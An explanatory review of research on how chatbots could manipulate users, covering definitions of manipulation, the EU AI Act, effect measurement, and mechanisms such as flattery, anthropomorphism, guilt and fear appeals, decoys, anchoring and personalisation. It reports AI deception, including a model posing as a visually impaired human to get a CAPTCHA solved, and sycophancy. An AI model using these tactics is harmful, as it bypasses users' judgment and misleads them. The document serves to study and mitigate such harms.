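# How conversational AI can manipulate people: mechanisms and evidence

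## What manipulation means and how its effects are measured

Chatbots, or conversational AI systems, are computer programs that converse with people in ordinary language. People use them to find information, draft documents and get advice about money, health and relationships. Some products, such as Replika, offer companionship. Chatbots used in these ways can change what people believe and choose. Often people want this influence, as when someone signs up for a coaching app hoping it will talk them into exercising. The concern about manipulation is narrower: a chatbot might influence people by bypassing their judgment instead of informing it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that chatbots create a new kind of manipulation risk because they can adapt to each message, influence users over long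 periods in steps too small to notice, and hold most conversations without human review.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The model writes a reply by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. After this training it can continue a text but converses poorly, so in a second stage, called post-training, developers train it on examples of good replies and then adjust it towards the replies that human raters prefer. The company that deploys the chatbot adds a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation and are normally hidden from the user. The chatbot remembers mainly because the software feeds the earlier conversation back to the model at each turn. Some products also store notes about the user and insert them into later sessions. Any of these layers can change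 how a chatbot influences people. Raters may reward flattery, the company may write a sales target into the system prompt, and stored details may help to tailor a message to the user.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is any influence, short of force or threat, that shapes what someone believes, prefers or does. Some philosophers use the word only for argument, while others extend it to threats. El-Sayed and colleagues take a position between these, treating both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion. They exclude coercion because it works by leaving the person no acceptable alternative.

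In a hypothetical case, a customer asks her bank's chatbot whether to move her savings into an investment fund. If the chatbot sets out the fund's fees, its past returns and the chance of a loss, and argues that she has twenty years to recover from one, that is rational persuasion, because it gives her relevant facts and sound reasons that she can examine. If it tells her that most customers her age have already invested and asks how she will explain to her children that she waited, that is manipulation, even if everything it says is true. If it falsely tells her that the state guarantees the fund against losses, that is deception, the form of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Threatening to block her bank card until she signs would be coercion. Real messages are rarely this clear-cut. A reply that gave her the correct fees and then played on her guilt would be persuasion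 in the umbrella sense, part rational and part manipulative, and El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures make the distinction hard to maintain in practice.

The remark about other customers exploits a heuristic, a shortcut in judgment that usually serves well. Following the majority and trusting an expert are both heuristics. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that under uncertainty, simple rules often lead to better decisions than elaborate analysis. But relying on a heuristic can also lead to systematic, predictable errors, called cognitive biases. Because these errors are predictable, other people can exploit them. For example, people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so a seller who knows this will describe the customer's savings account as money she loses every month.

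El-Sayed and colleagues define output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it does so by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Without the third condition, the definition would be far too broad, since a friendly tone or a clear layout also relies on mental shortcuts. Rational persuasion requires that the person can understand the reasons given. If the chatbot overwhelmed the customer with financial jargon she could not follow, El-Sayed and colleagues would class this as manipulation disguised as argument.

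### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

The guilt trip in the bank example is fairly easy to spot, so on one influential view it may not count as manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was moving them. People who know that someone is trying to persuade or even threaten them can take that into account and still make their own decision, but they cannot do this when the influence is hidden. Susser and colleagues apply the same test to "nudges", small changes to the setting in which people choose. A nutrition label influences people openly, whereas placing healthier food at eye level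 in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies with cases in which the influence is not hidden. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a woman who works in online marketing knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but still begins to doubt her plans. Susser and colleagues anticipated such examples and suspect that most are attempts at hidden influence that were noticed. That explanation does not fit the father, who never tries to hide what he is doing.

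Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether a salesman manipulates a buyer by appealing to her pride depends on whether she is alert or lucky enough to see through it, even though he behaves the same way in both cases. Policymakers might then conclude that they should educate the targets and leave the manipulators alone. This objection is weaker than Klenk suggests. Susser and colleagues write both that attempted covertness is central to manipulation and that, strictly speaking, an attempt succeeds only when the target is unaware. Klenk takes the second statement as their definition. If we separate attempt from success, the salesman still attempted to manipulate the buyer, which answers most of the objection, though the case of the openly anxious father is still a problem for their view.

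Klenk defines manipulation by a kind of unconcern rather than by concealment. A manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits the buyer still manipulates her if he appeals to her pride because it sells, and would have done so whether or not it showed her anything about the car. Klenk first called this carelessness and later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, indifference, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. The drawback is that the account counts a good deal of ordinary selling and parenting as manipulative. Klenk accepts this because, in Klenk's view, manipulation is not always wrong.

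The choice between these accounts determines what a critic must prove to call a chatbot manipulative. Suppose post-training made a model flattering because raters liked flattering replies. No engineer meant to exploit anyone, and whether the model has intentions of its own is an open question. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation only if someone meant to influence the user covertly. Klenk requires less, though the manipulator must still aim at some effect. He would ask whether the designers chose a feature because it shows users their reasons or because it keeps them engaged. Flattery that survived training only because it pleased raters seems to show indifference to whether users see their reasons. But Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons at all, since most of them cannot grasp even causation, a premise he takes from a 2018 book. If he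 is right, his account makes a chatbot that lists accurate fund fees as manipulative as one that plays on guilt.

El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. Their three conditions concern a message's likely effect and the means by which it works, and don't include intention or concealment. Researchers can therefore look for manipulation in a transcript without determining what, if anything, the model was trying to do. But the definition doesn't let them distinguish a model that manipulates deliberately from one that only reproduces sales language from its training text.

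### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

Process harm is harm done by the way a person is influenced, whatever the result. Outcome harm results from what the person comes to believe or do. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily does no process harm, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the advice might lead that person into an eating disorder. A chatbot that shames a reluctant patient into seeing a doctor may save his life and still wrong him. Many philosophers treat manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. It is less certain that manipulation always reduces a person's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers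 need to test for a loss of autonomy rather than assume it.

The EU's AI Act defines prohibited manipulation partly by its outcome. Article 5(1)(a), in the final wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions are met. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". If the bank's chatbot guilt-tripped its customer into a good investment, there would be process harm but no breach of the article.

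The Act's ban extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist, according to *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in its preamble. Under the same passage, a provider need not intend significant harm, harms may accumulate over time, and lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Although the Act uses the word "purposefully", *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, concludes from the European Commission's guidelines that the ban can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines, issued in February 2025, include the example of a general-purpose chatbot, under which its provider should build in safeguards before release. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is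 higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but about a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

Experimenters cannot use the legal threshold of significant harm, because inflicting such harm on volunteers would be unethical. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that small individual harms may amount to a large one across a society, and that developers testing a model before release can observe its behaviour more reliably than its consequences. They use a proxy for each kind of harm. For process harm, they measure propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt. For outcome harm, they measure efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to the model. Efficacy is easier to misread,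 because a changed mind need not leave anyone worse off. Good arguments also change minds, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

### Units of effect

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and rate it again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 46, it has increased by six percentage points. The same change can be described as a 15% increase, which sounds more impressive. Changes in the share of participants are also measured in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% of participants is an increase of ten percentage points.

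Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a five-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. This conversion makes results from a 100-point scale roughly comparable with those from a seven-point scale, but it depends on the sample. The same five-point shift is a larger effect in standard deviations when people in the group mostly agree, because their answers spread less.

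For actions that people either take or do not take, such as signing a petition, many studies report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who acted divided by the number who did not. Suppose that 30 of 100 people sign after talking to a chatbot, and 20 of 100 sign in a comparison group. The odds ratio is then

(30/70) / (20/80) = 0.43 / 0.25 ≈ 1.7.

A value of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, 1.5 times as many people signed, not 1.7 times as many, and the difference is ten percentage points. The odds ratio is close to the simple ratio when few people act, but the gap grows as the action becomes more common. With 90 signatures against 80, the odds ratio is 2.25, although the first group produced only an eighth more signatures.

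### What a control group can isolate

People's answers can change between the first survey and the second for reasons other than the chatbot. They go on thinking about the topic, those who gave an extreme answer at first tend to give a milder one later, and some guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. To account for these changes, researchers use a control group that answers the same questions without talking to the chatbot about the topic. They assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike, on average, at the start. If the chatbot group moves by eight points and the control group by five, the estimated effect of the chatbot is three points.

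The meaning of those three points depends on what the control group did. If it did nothing, the difference includes the effect of everything the chatbot supplied, including plain information. Some researchers instead give the control group a static message, a fixed text on the same topic. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants turned over information cards while the others exchanged at least five turns with a chatbot. Both the cards and the chatbot favoured one option, so the comparison measures what the conversation added beyond one-sided text. A difference near zero could mean that the cards persuaded people about as well as the chatbot.

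Comparing a chatbot with a static message lets researchers subtract the effect of reading about the subject. The comparison does not isolate the effect of manipulation, or even of conversation, because the chatbot may also have supplied more or better facts or held people's attention for longer. Isolating the effect of conversation would require a static text of the same length with the same claims, while isolating manipulation would require two chatbots that argue for the same thing with the same facts, only one of which uses manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues come fairly close to the second design. They used system prompts to give two versions of a chatbot a covert goal, telling one to pursue it with specified manipulative cues and the other not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. However, a chatbot told to appeal to guilt or fear may devote fewer sentences to facts,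 in which case the two versions would also differ in how much they inform people.

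## How features of a chatbot could exploit shortcuts in judgment

To compare a manipulative chatbot with an honest one, researchers need a theory of what the manipulative one does differently. El-Sayed and colleagues offer one, a map of six mechanisms of persuasion and the features of a language model that contribute to each. They compiled it from published research and from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only mechanisms that earlier work had clearly linked to persuasion. Much of that work was about people persuading other people, or about robots and older computer programs. The map is therefore mostly a collection of hypotheses about present-day chatbots, and El-Sayed and colleagues call it a starting point.

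### Why a conversation might be riskier than a fixed message

A chatbot can answer an objection in its next message and try another approach if one fails, whereas a leaflet makes the same case to every reader. Dialogue in which each reply fits what the other party has just said is called reciprocal exchange. El-Sayed and colleagues expect it to allow more targeted manipulation. It also allows better advice, since a good doctor responds to the patient's actual worry.

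Small shifts in opinion could add up over many conversations. Suppose that a companion app lowers a user's opinion of her sister by one point on a 100-point scale in each conversation. She would not notice a one-point change, and a survey before and after a single conversation would probably not detect it either. After thirty conversations, the total would be thirty points if each shift lasted until the next and later shifts were as large as the first. But opinions often drift back, and a friendly phone call from the sister could undo the change.

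The remaining concern is oversight, because people hold far more conversations with chatbots than anyone could read. A manipulative pattern in a chatbot's replies could therefore affect many users before a human reviewer saw it, though this does not make any single message more persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues cite this difficulty of oversight as a reason for precaution. As a partial remedy, they propose using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag manipulative replies automatically.

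Reciprocal exchange, a form of conversation, is easy to confuse with the norm of reciprocity, a social rule that motivates people to return favours, concessions and confidences. A charity that posts free greeting cards with its appeal for money relies on the norm without any conversation. A chatbot that asks for a user's shoe size before recommending a shoe uses reciprocal exchange but not the norm. A fundraising chatbot could combine the two by asking for £50 a month and, when the user refuses, asking for £10. The user sees a concession and feels that she should make one too, although £10 may have been the target all along. The map surprisingly omits the norm of reciprocity, even though a chatbot can offer favours and confidences very easily.

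### Liking, and the sense of talking to someone

People agree more readily to requests from those they like. This shortcut is usually reliable, since people who are friendly often mean well. El-Sayed and colleagues base their first mechanism, trust and rapport, on this shortcut. The features that contribute to it are politeness, praise, mirroring the user's mood, claims to share the user's interests, and remarks about the relationship, such as saying that the chatbot and the user understand each other.

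In the bank example, the chatbot might praise the customer for reading about investment funds before asking, and she comes to like it. When it recommends the bank's own fund, she treats its friendliness as a sign that the advice is good and does not compare the fees. Any of these steps can fail. She may find the praise hollow, or she may like the chatbot and compare the fees anyway. A 1997 study of flattery by computers, cited by El-Sayed and colleagues, found that under some conditions people who received praise thought better of the interaction. That supports the early steps but does not show whether praise changes people's decisions.

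Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not the user is right, can work through liking, but it can also work without it. If a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him and the chatbot agrees, he may count its reply as a second opinion, although it only repeated his own, and become more certain without having learned anything. The definition of manipulation covers reinforcing a belief as well as changing one.

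Anthropomorphism, attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to a machine, can trigger various social shortcuts that would otherwise not apply. If a companion app says that it will be lonely when the user leaves, a user who half believes it may stay for another hour out of guilt. In text, the words "I" and "me", a human name, a role such as "tutor", and expressions of feeling all encourage anthropomorphism. Voices add intonation, and avatars add faces, gaze and gestures. The effect probably varies between people, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which anthropomorphic appeals worked especially well on people who were seeking social connection. It also depends on which emotion the chatbot arouses. In research on human persuasion, guilt tends to make people agree, whereas anger sometimes makes them argue back.

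El-Sayed and colleagues think that rapport and anthropomorphism always carry some risk of deception, because a warm manner suggests feelings and bonds that, in their view, AI systems don't have. The risk is smaller if the chatbot is open about being a machine, because a user who knows this can enjoy its good manners without believing anything false about it.

### False authority and pressure

Trusting experts spares people from checking everything themselves. People recognise expertise partly by a fluent and confident manner, which in humans tends to accompany knowledge. A language model can write fluently and confidently about things it gets wrong, so its manner is not a reliable sign of expertise. One lawyer believed that fictitious court cases supplied by a chatbot were real. Citations in the proper legal form look like the work of someone who has read the cases, so a reader who trusts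 their form has no obvious reason to look them up.

False authority is one feature of the mechanism that El-Sayed and colleagues call deception and lack of transparency. Others include unlabeled, realistic synthetic voices and images, and false claims about identity. In one incident they cite from OpenAI, a model convinced a person that it was a visually impaired human to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. Deception can work even on people who don't rely on mental shortcuts, because sound reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a harmful conclusion.

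The map uses a loose definition of deception. A speaker who says something false may be mistaken, lying, or indifferent to whether it is true, and in ordinary usage only the lie is deception. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge these differences in a footnote but set them aside. This is consistent with how they define manipulation, by a message's effects and means, but it puts a chatbot's invented court case in the same category as deliberate fraud.

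The manipulative strategies in the map are tactics that most people would recognise as pressure. Several use social proof, the shortcut of treating what most people do as a guide to what is right. If every other hiker on a path has turned back, for example, there is probably a reason. A chatbot exploits this shortcut, and adds a threat of disapproval, when it tells a user that most people would oppose her decision. El-Sayed and colleagues call this "social conformity pressure" rather than peer pressure because a chatbot cannot be a member of the user's peer group.

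Other tactics exploit the fear of loss. Fearmongering exaggerates small dangers, often by repeating them or treating isolated incidents as a trend. A chatbot selling burglar alarms might mention one nearby break-in and then keep referring to "the rise in break-ins". The user pictures her own home after a burglary, and because the loss is vivid and seems close, she buys an alarm without asking how likely a burglary is. The list also includes gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), setting "us" against "them", scapegoating, false promises of reward, and threats. Threats fit awkwardly because El-Sayed and colleagues exclude coercion from persuasion, but most users could resist their example, a chatbot threatening to end the conversation.

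Tactics that work between people may not work when a chatbot uses them. Akbulut and colleagues searched their transcripts for eight tactics. Participants' beliefs and behaviour changed less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, while their beliefs changed more when it tried to turn them against another group or make them distrust their surroundings. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. Still, they don't support the idea that guilt from a chatbot produces agreement the way guilt from a person does.

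### Rearranging the choice

Anyone who presents options has to order and describe them somehow. Alteration of the choice environment means influencing decisions through that order and wording, and it can work even when every statement is true.

In anchoring, people rely heavily on the first number they meet, even if it tells them nothing, and then adjust too little. Suppose a phone company sells one plan at £10 a month for 5 GB of data and another at £20 for 20 GB. A customer who uses about 4 GB a month, but doesn't know it, asks the company's chatbot which plan she needs. The chatbot asks whether she uses more or less than 15 GB. She thinks it must be less, works downwards from 15 and settles on 6, which is more than the £10 plan allows. If the chatbot had simply asked how much she uses, she might have guessed 3 or 4.

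She uses 6 GB and is torn, because the £10 plan might run out and the £20 plan costs twice as much. The chatbot then mentions a third plan, which offers 15 GB for £22. Hardly anyone would buy it, since the £20 plan gives more data for less money. But it is not clearly worse than the £10 plan, which is cheaper and has less data. The £22 plan is a decoy. She can easily see that the £20 plan is better, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Standard theories of rational choice assume that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular, and the decoy effect violates that assumption.

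Finally, the chatbot tells her that it has put the £20 plan in her basket and that she can change it later. People tend to stay with a default, the option they get if they do nothing, perhaps because changing it takes effort or because they take it as a recommendation. She keeps the plan and pays £120 a year more than she needs to. A website could do all of this with fixed text, but the chatbot can tell from her answer that she is undecided, so it could show the decoy only to customers who hesitate.

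A decoy gives people a reason to choose between two options only if it is clearly worse than one and not clearly worse than the other. The example El-Sayed and colleagues give is too loose. They suggest that a recommendation far from the user's tastes could change how good the other recommendations seem, but that would be a contrast effect, which might make all of them seem better by the same amount.

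Framing changes the description of an outcome without changing the options. If a patient asks a chatbot about an operation, it could reply that 90 of 100 patients survive or that 10 of 100 die. Both replies describe the same result, but she may agree to the operation after the first, which directs her attention to recovery, and put it off after the second, which directs it to death. An honest chatbot could give both figures.

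A related technique changes the point from which people measure gains and losses. A saver whose £10,000 has fallen to £9,000 over the past year might have to choose between a certain £9,500 and an even chance of £10,000 or £9,000. If the chatbot measures from today's value, the certain option is a gain of £500 and the gamble is an even chance of gaining £1,000 or nothing. If it measures from last year's value, the certain option is a loss of £500 and the gamble is an even chance of losing £1,000 or nothing. The final sums are the same, but people tend to prefer the certain option when thinking about gains and the gamble when thinking about losses, so a chatbot could steer the saver either way by choosing the starting point. It could also steer the saver by cherry-picking, for example by leaving out the fee for the gamble.

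### Does personalisation deserve its low rank?

El-Sayed and colleagues rank the six mechanisms by how likely each is to cause process harm, whatever the setting. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest. Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and alteration of the choice environment are intermediate, and personalisation ranks lowest. The researchers want the ranking to help developers decide which safeguards to build first, but they admit that it is inexact.

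Manipulative strategies rank highest on this criterion almost by definition, because they are ways of bypassing someone's judgment. The ranking doesn't account for how often a chatbot uses a mechanism or how well the mechanism works. A mechanism that does slight damage in nearly every reply could therefore do more total harm than gaslighting, if gaslighting is rare.

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known or inferred about the individual. A chatbot can draw on earlier messages, stored preferences, or the user's opinions, mood or personality profile. El-Sayed and colleagues give personalisation a low rank because it need not interfere with anyone's reasoning. To persuade people to take the train, a chatbot could stress speed to someone in a hurry and carbon emissions to someone who worries about the climate, and both would receive a relevant reason. Someone with a history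 of burnout may even be owed a different argument for taking a break than the one that suits everyone else.

Personalisation can be harmless, but so can the intermediate mechanisms. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with human traits can give factual arguments and that every conversation arranges information in some way. They rank rapport and anthropomorphism higher than personalisation because a machine's warmth can suggest feelings it lacks. That reason does not apply to the choice environment, which they rank higher because some ways of arranging information exploit biases. Some ways of personalising do too. Their own list includes identifying highly neurotic users in order to frighten them, and an assistant that learns a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows him less that would contradict those doubts. If harmful uses count against the choice environment,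 they should also count against personalisation.

Personalisation ranks lowest among the mechanisms, which is also in tension with the argument that chatbots pose a new kind of risk. Chatbots are supposed to be more dangerous than leaflets because they adjust to each user, and the map lists the use of a person's earlier messages as a form of personalisation.

Personalisation makes more sense as a multiplier of whatever effect the appeals already have. Suppose 1,000 users fall into five equal groups, each susceptible to a different appeal, such as fear, flattery or guilt. Each appeal changes the decisions of 10% of people in the matching group and 1% of everyone else. If the chatbot uses the same appeal on everyone, it changes 28 decisions, 20 in the matching group and 8 among the other 800 people. If it gives each person the appeal that suits them, it changes 100. But if it guesses no better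 than chance which appeal suits each person, the expected total falls back to 28, and if none of the appeals works on anyone, personalisation adds nothing.

How much personalisation matters therefore depends on whether chatbots can tell who is susceptible to what, and on how much difference that knowledge makes. Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings so far as conflicting, with one study reporting a clear advantage for tailored messages and another only small effects. If small effects are typical, the low rank could be right in practice, but because personalisation adds little rather than for the reason El-Sayed and colleagues give.

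### The rival account: chatbots mostly inform

All six mechanisms could be real and still explain only a small part of the influence that chatbots have. A rival account is that chatbots persuade mainly by quickly supplying relevant information in response to what the user wants to know. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a standard theory from social psychology that helps to clarify this disagreement. It distinguishes two routes by which a message may change someone's attitude. People on the central route weigh the arguments carefully, which the theory calls "elaboration", while people on the peripheral route rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or apparent expertise. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, such as whether the subject matters to them, and their ability, such as whether they have the time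 and background knowledge.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement. They varied how relevant the product was to the students, whether the arguments for it were strong or weak, and whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or average citizens. The quality of the arguments had a larger effect on students with a high stake in the product than on those with a low stake, and the reverse was true of the endorsers. This suggests that a chatbot's flattery and confident tone should matter most when someone is asking idly, and its reasons should matter most when the decision is important to them.

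The model also suggests that personalisation does not always exploit people, because a message that concerns someone personally gives them a motive to examine it. That scrutiny should make a chatbot more persuasive if its arguments are good and less persuasive if they are poor. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes the similar point that tailored arguments should succeed more often with people who are reflecting on what they hear. It also describes the peripheral route as people's default, because it takes less effort, so a chatbot's users may rely on it much of the time.

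The two routes do not correspond to manipulation and rational persuasion. A patient who follows her doctor's advice because the doctor is an expert is taking the peripheral route, but nobody has manipulated her. If a chatbot gives someone a false statistic and he weighs it carefully, it has deceived him by the central route. The information account is therefore a claim about how chatbots change minds, not about whether the information they give is true.

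Psychologists disagree about the elaboration likelihood model. According to Simply Psychology's educational summary, *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But critics say the model is hard to refute. The same feature can serve as a cue, an argument, or a source of bias, depending on how carefully the person is thinking, so any apparent failure can be explained by giving the feature another role. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a single route to persuasion, in which "an expert recommends it" and a page of test results are both evidence and differ mainly in how hard they are to process. If that is right, relying on a cue is not a lesser kind of thinking, and critics of chatbots should ask whether a cue reliably indicates what it seems to, since a language model's confident tone often does not.

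Chatbots' replies when they are not told to persuade give the information account some initial support. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) generated 6,000 conversations between five language models and simulated users, starting from questions on the discussion site Reddit. They told the chatbot to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in the others. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. When the chatbots were not told to persuade, 68.9% of their replies appealed to logic and 34.3% used framing, the next most common technique. Only 22.6% of popular human answers to the same Reddit posts appealed to logic, and people relied more on negative emotion and on the testimony of non-experts.

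Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall, and compliments and affirmation were also more common in those conversations. Poungpeth and colleagues counted appeals to reciprocity as a separate technique and found them most distinctively in replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chatbots may therefore influence people by informing them when the subject is politics, and more through rapport when people are in distress.

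These labels are weak evidence of what persuades people, because they record which techniques a model used with simulated users, not which ones changed anyone's mind. A "logical appeal" can also rest on false premises. The labels were very broad, too. All but 3 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, so ordinary explanations must often have counted as persuasion.

### Predictions that separate the two accounts

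Researchers can test the accounts against each other in experiments with human participants, because the accounts imply different results when one thing changes and the rest stays constant.

| What the researcher changes | If chatbots mainly exploit shortcuts | If chatbots mainly inform |
|---|---|---|
| Adds flattery or warmth to the same facts | People change their minds more | Little difference |
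| Removes relevant facts but keeps the tone | Little difference | People change their minds much less |
| Replaces strong arguments with weak ones | Little difference | People change their minds much less |
| Distracts or hurries the user | The chatbot's influence grows | Its influence shrinks |
| Warns that the chatbot is trying to persuade | Its influence shrinks | Its influence mostly survives |
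| Gives the same claims in a fixed text | The text persuades much less | The text persuades about as well |
| Tailors the message | Matching it to a person's weaknesses helps most | Matching it to a person's questions helps most |
| Waits a month before asking again | Most of the change has gone | Much of the change remains |

The distraction test assumes that people fall back on cues when they cannot think a message through. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) attributes to the psychologist Shelly Chaiken the similar claim that people rely more on signs of expertise when something limits their ability to process the message. The prediction about time comes from Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which careful weighing produces more lasting attitudes than cues do. Among people who use a chatbot every day, it is a poor way to tell which process shaped an attitude,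 since the chatbot can renew its flattery before the effect fades.

The effects of warnings are harder to interpret than the table suggests. As *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine the message more closely. Resistance would make both sound arguments and flattery less persuasive, while closer examination would weaken only the flattery. A warning that has no effect also proves little by itself, because the facts may have held up under scrutiny or users may have been unable to spot the tactic even when looking for one.

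Counting facts is another shortcut that a chatbot could exploit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports political experiments with 76,977 participants, which suggest that dense information is a main source of influence. But *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the number of arguments may sway a distracted audience, even when the arguments are superficial. A long list of facts could therefore persuade people by making the chatbot look knowledgeable. To test whether people respond to the facts themselves or to this impression, a researcher could keep the number of facts constant and vary their relevance. If irrelevant facts persuade people as much as relevant ones, people are responding to the appearance of evidence.

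Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to increase elaboration directly by having some participants converse with OpenAI's GPT-4 while others read a single message from it. Neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. This result is evidence against a large role for adapting to the user, which both accounts allow for in some form, and it fits the prediction that fixed text can persuade about as well. It does not show that participants were weighing reasons, because a generic message can also persuade by looking authoritative.

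Chatbots might still be manipulating people even if every result fell in the right-hand column. A plausible false claim would persuade people through its content, even after a general warning, and the effect would last for a month. To detect that kind of manipulation, researchers have to check whether the claims are true.

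## Experiments on flattery, warmth, disclosure and returned favours

Several of the mechanisms in the map by El-Sayed and colleagues work only if people apply social shortcuts to machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that they do, and that people treat computers and television much like real people and places. The book opens with preschool children, many of whom say that popcorn shown on a television would spill out if someone turned the set upside down. Adults know better, but Reeves and Nass argue that they still follow rules such as politeness with a computer, without believing that it is a person. To test the idea, researchers took a known finding about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. Some of these experiments measured whether people came to like the computer. Others measured whether people acted differently because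 of it, and only those results are evidence of persuasion.

### Favours, praise and confidences

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested the norm of reciprocity on 76 people. Each person first used a computer to search the web and got either very useful or mediocre results. They could then return the favour by comparing colours on a screen, supposedly to help a computer build a palette suited to human eyes. Half did this on the same computer and half on another, identical one. Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, and those who moved made 5.9. Both groups had received the same help, so a good mood or general gratitude cannot explain the difference. Among people who had received mediocre results, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass interpret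 as retaliation.

Read as labelled, the test statistic for the number of comparisons implies that two groups of about 19 people differed by nearly five standard deviations, which is hardly credible. If Fogg and Nass printed the square of the intended statistic by mistake, the difference would be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still very large. The favour was only about 44 extra seconds of time from people who stayed at the same computer, and it didn't require anyone to change their mind.

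The flattery experiment that El-Sayed and colleagues cite is also by Fogg and Nass (1997). In *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked on a cooperative task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance, but they were still in a better mood than people who received neutral feedback, and they rated their own performance, the computer and the interaction more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects, though all of these outcomes are feelings or ratings.

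*コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* (roughly, "Effects of a computer's messages on users' mood and choice of action") reports two later experiments in Japan that tested whether praise also makes people do what a computer suggests. In the first, 72 people played a quiz with a computer that praised them, criticised them or stayed neutral, and that sometimes suggested their answer was wrong. In the second, 60 people played a game that Fogg and Nass had also used, in which the computer tried to guess an animal they were thinking of. The computer then asked for help updating its database. Praise made people calmer and criticism made the computer less likable, but the kind of message did not affect how often people accepted the computer's suggestions and requests. People also did not rate the flattering computer very highly, so even the effect on liking was weaker than in 1997. Samples of this size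 could miss a modest effect on behaviour, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will do what a machine suggests because they enjoy its praise.

People also tend to return confidences. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had computers ask people for intimate information. Two things affected how much people revealed: reciprocity, where the computer first offers some information about itself, and sequence, where the questions start with harmless matters and become more personal. In a second experiment, Moon found that such exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions. Later, in a field experiment on dialogue programs with 386 people and an online follow-up with 182, both a conversational style and an offer that invited something in return made people more willing to give their email addresses.

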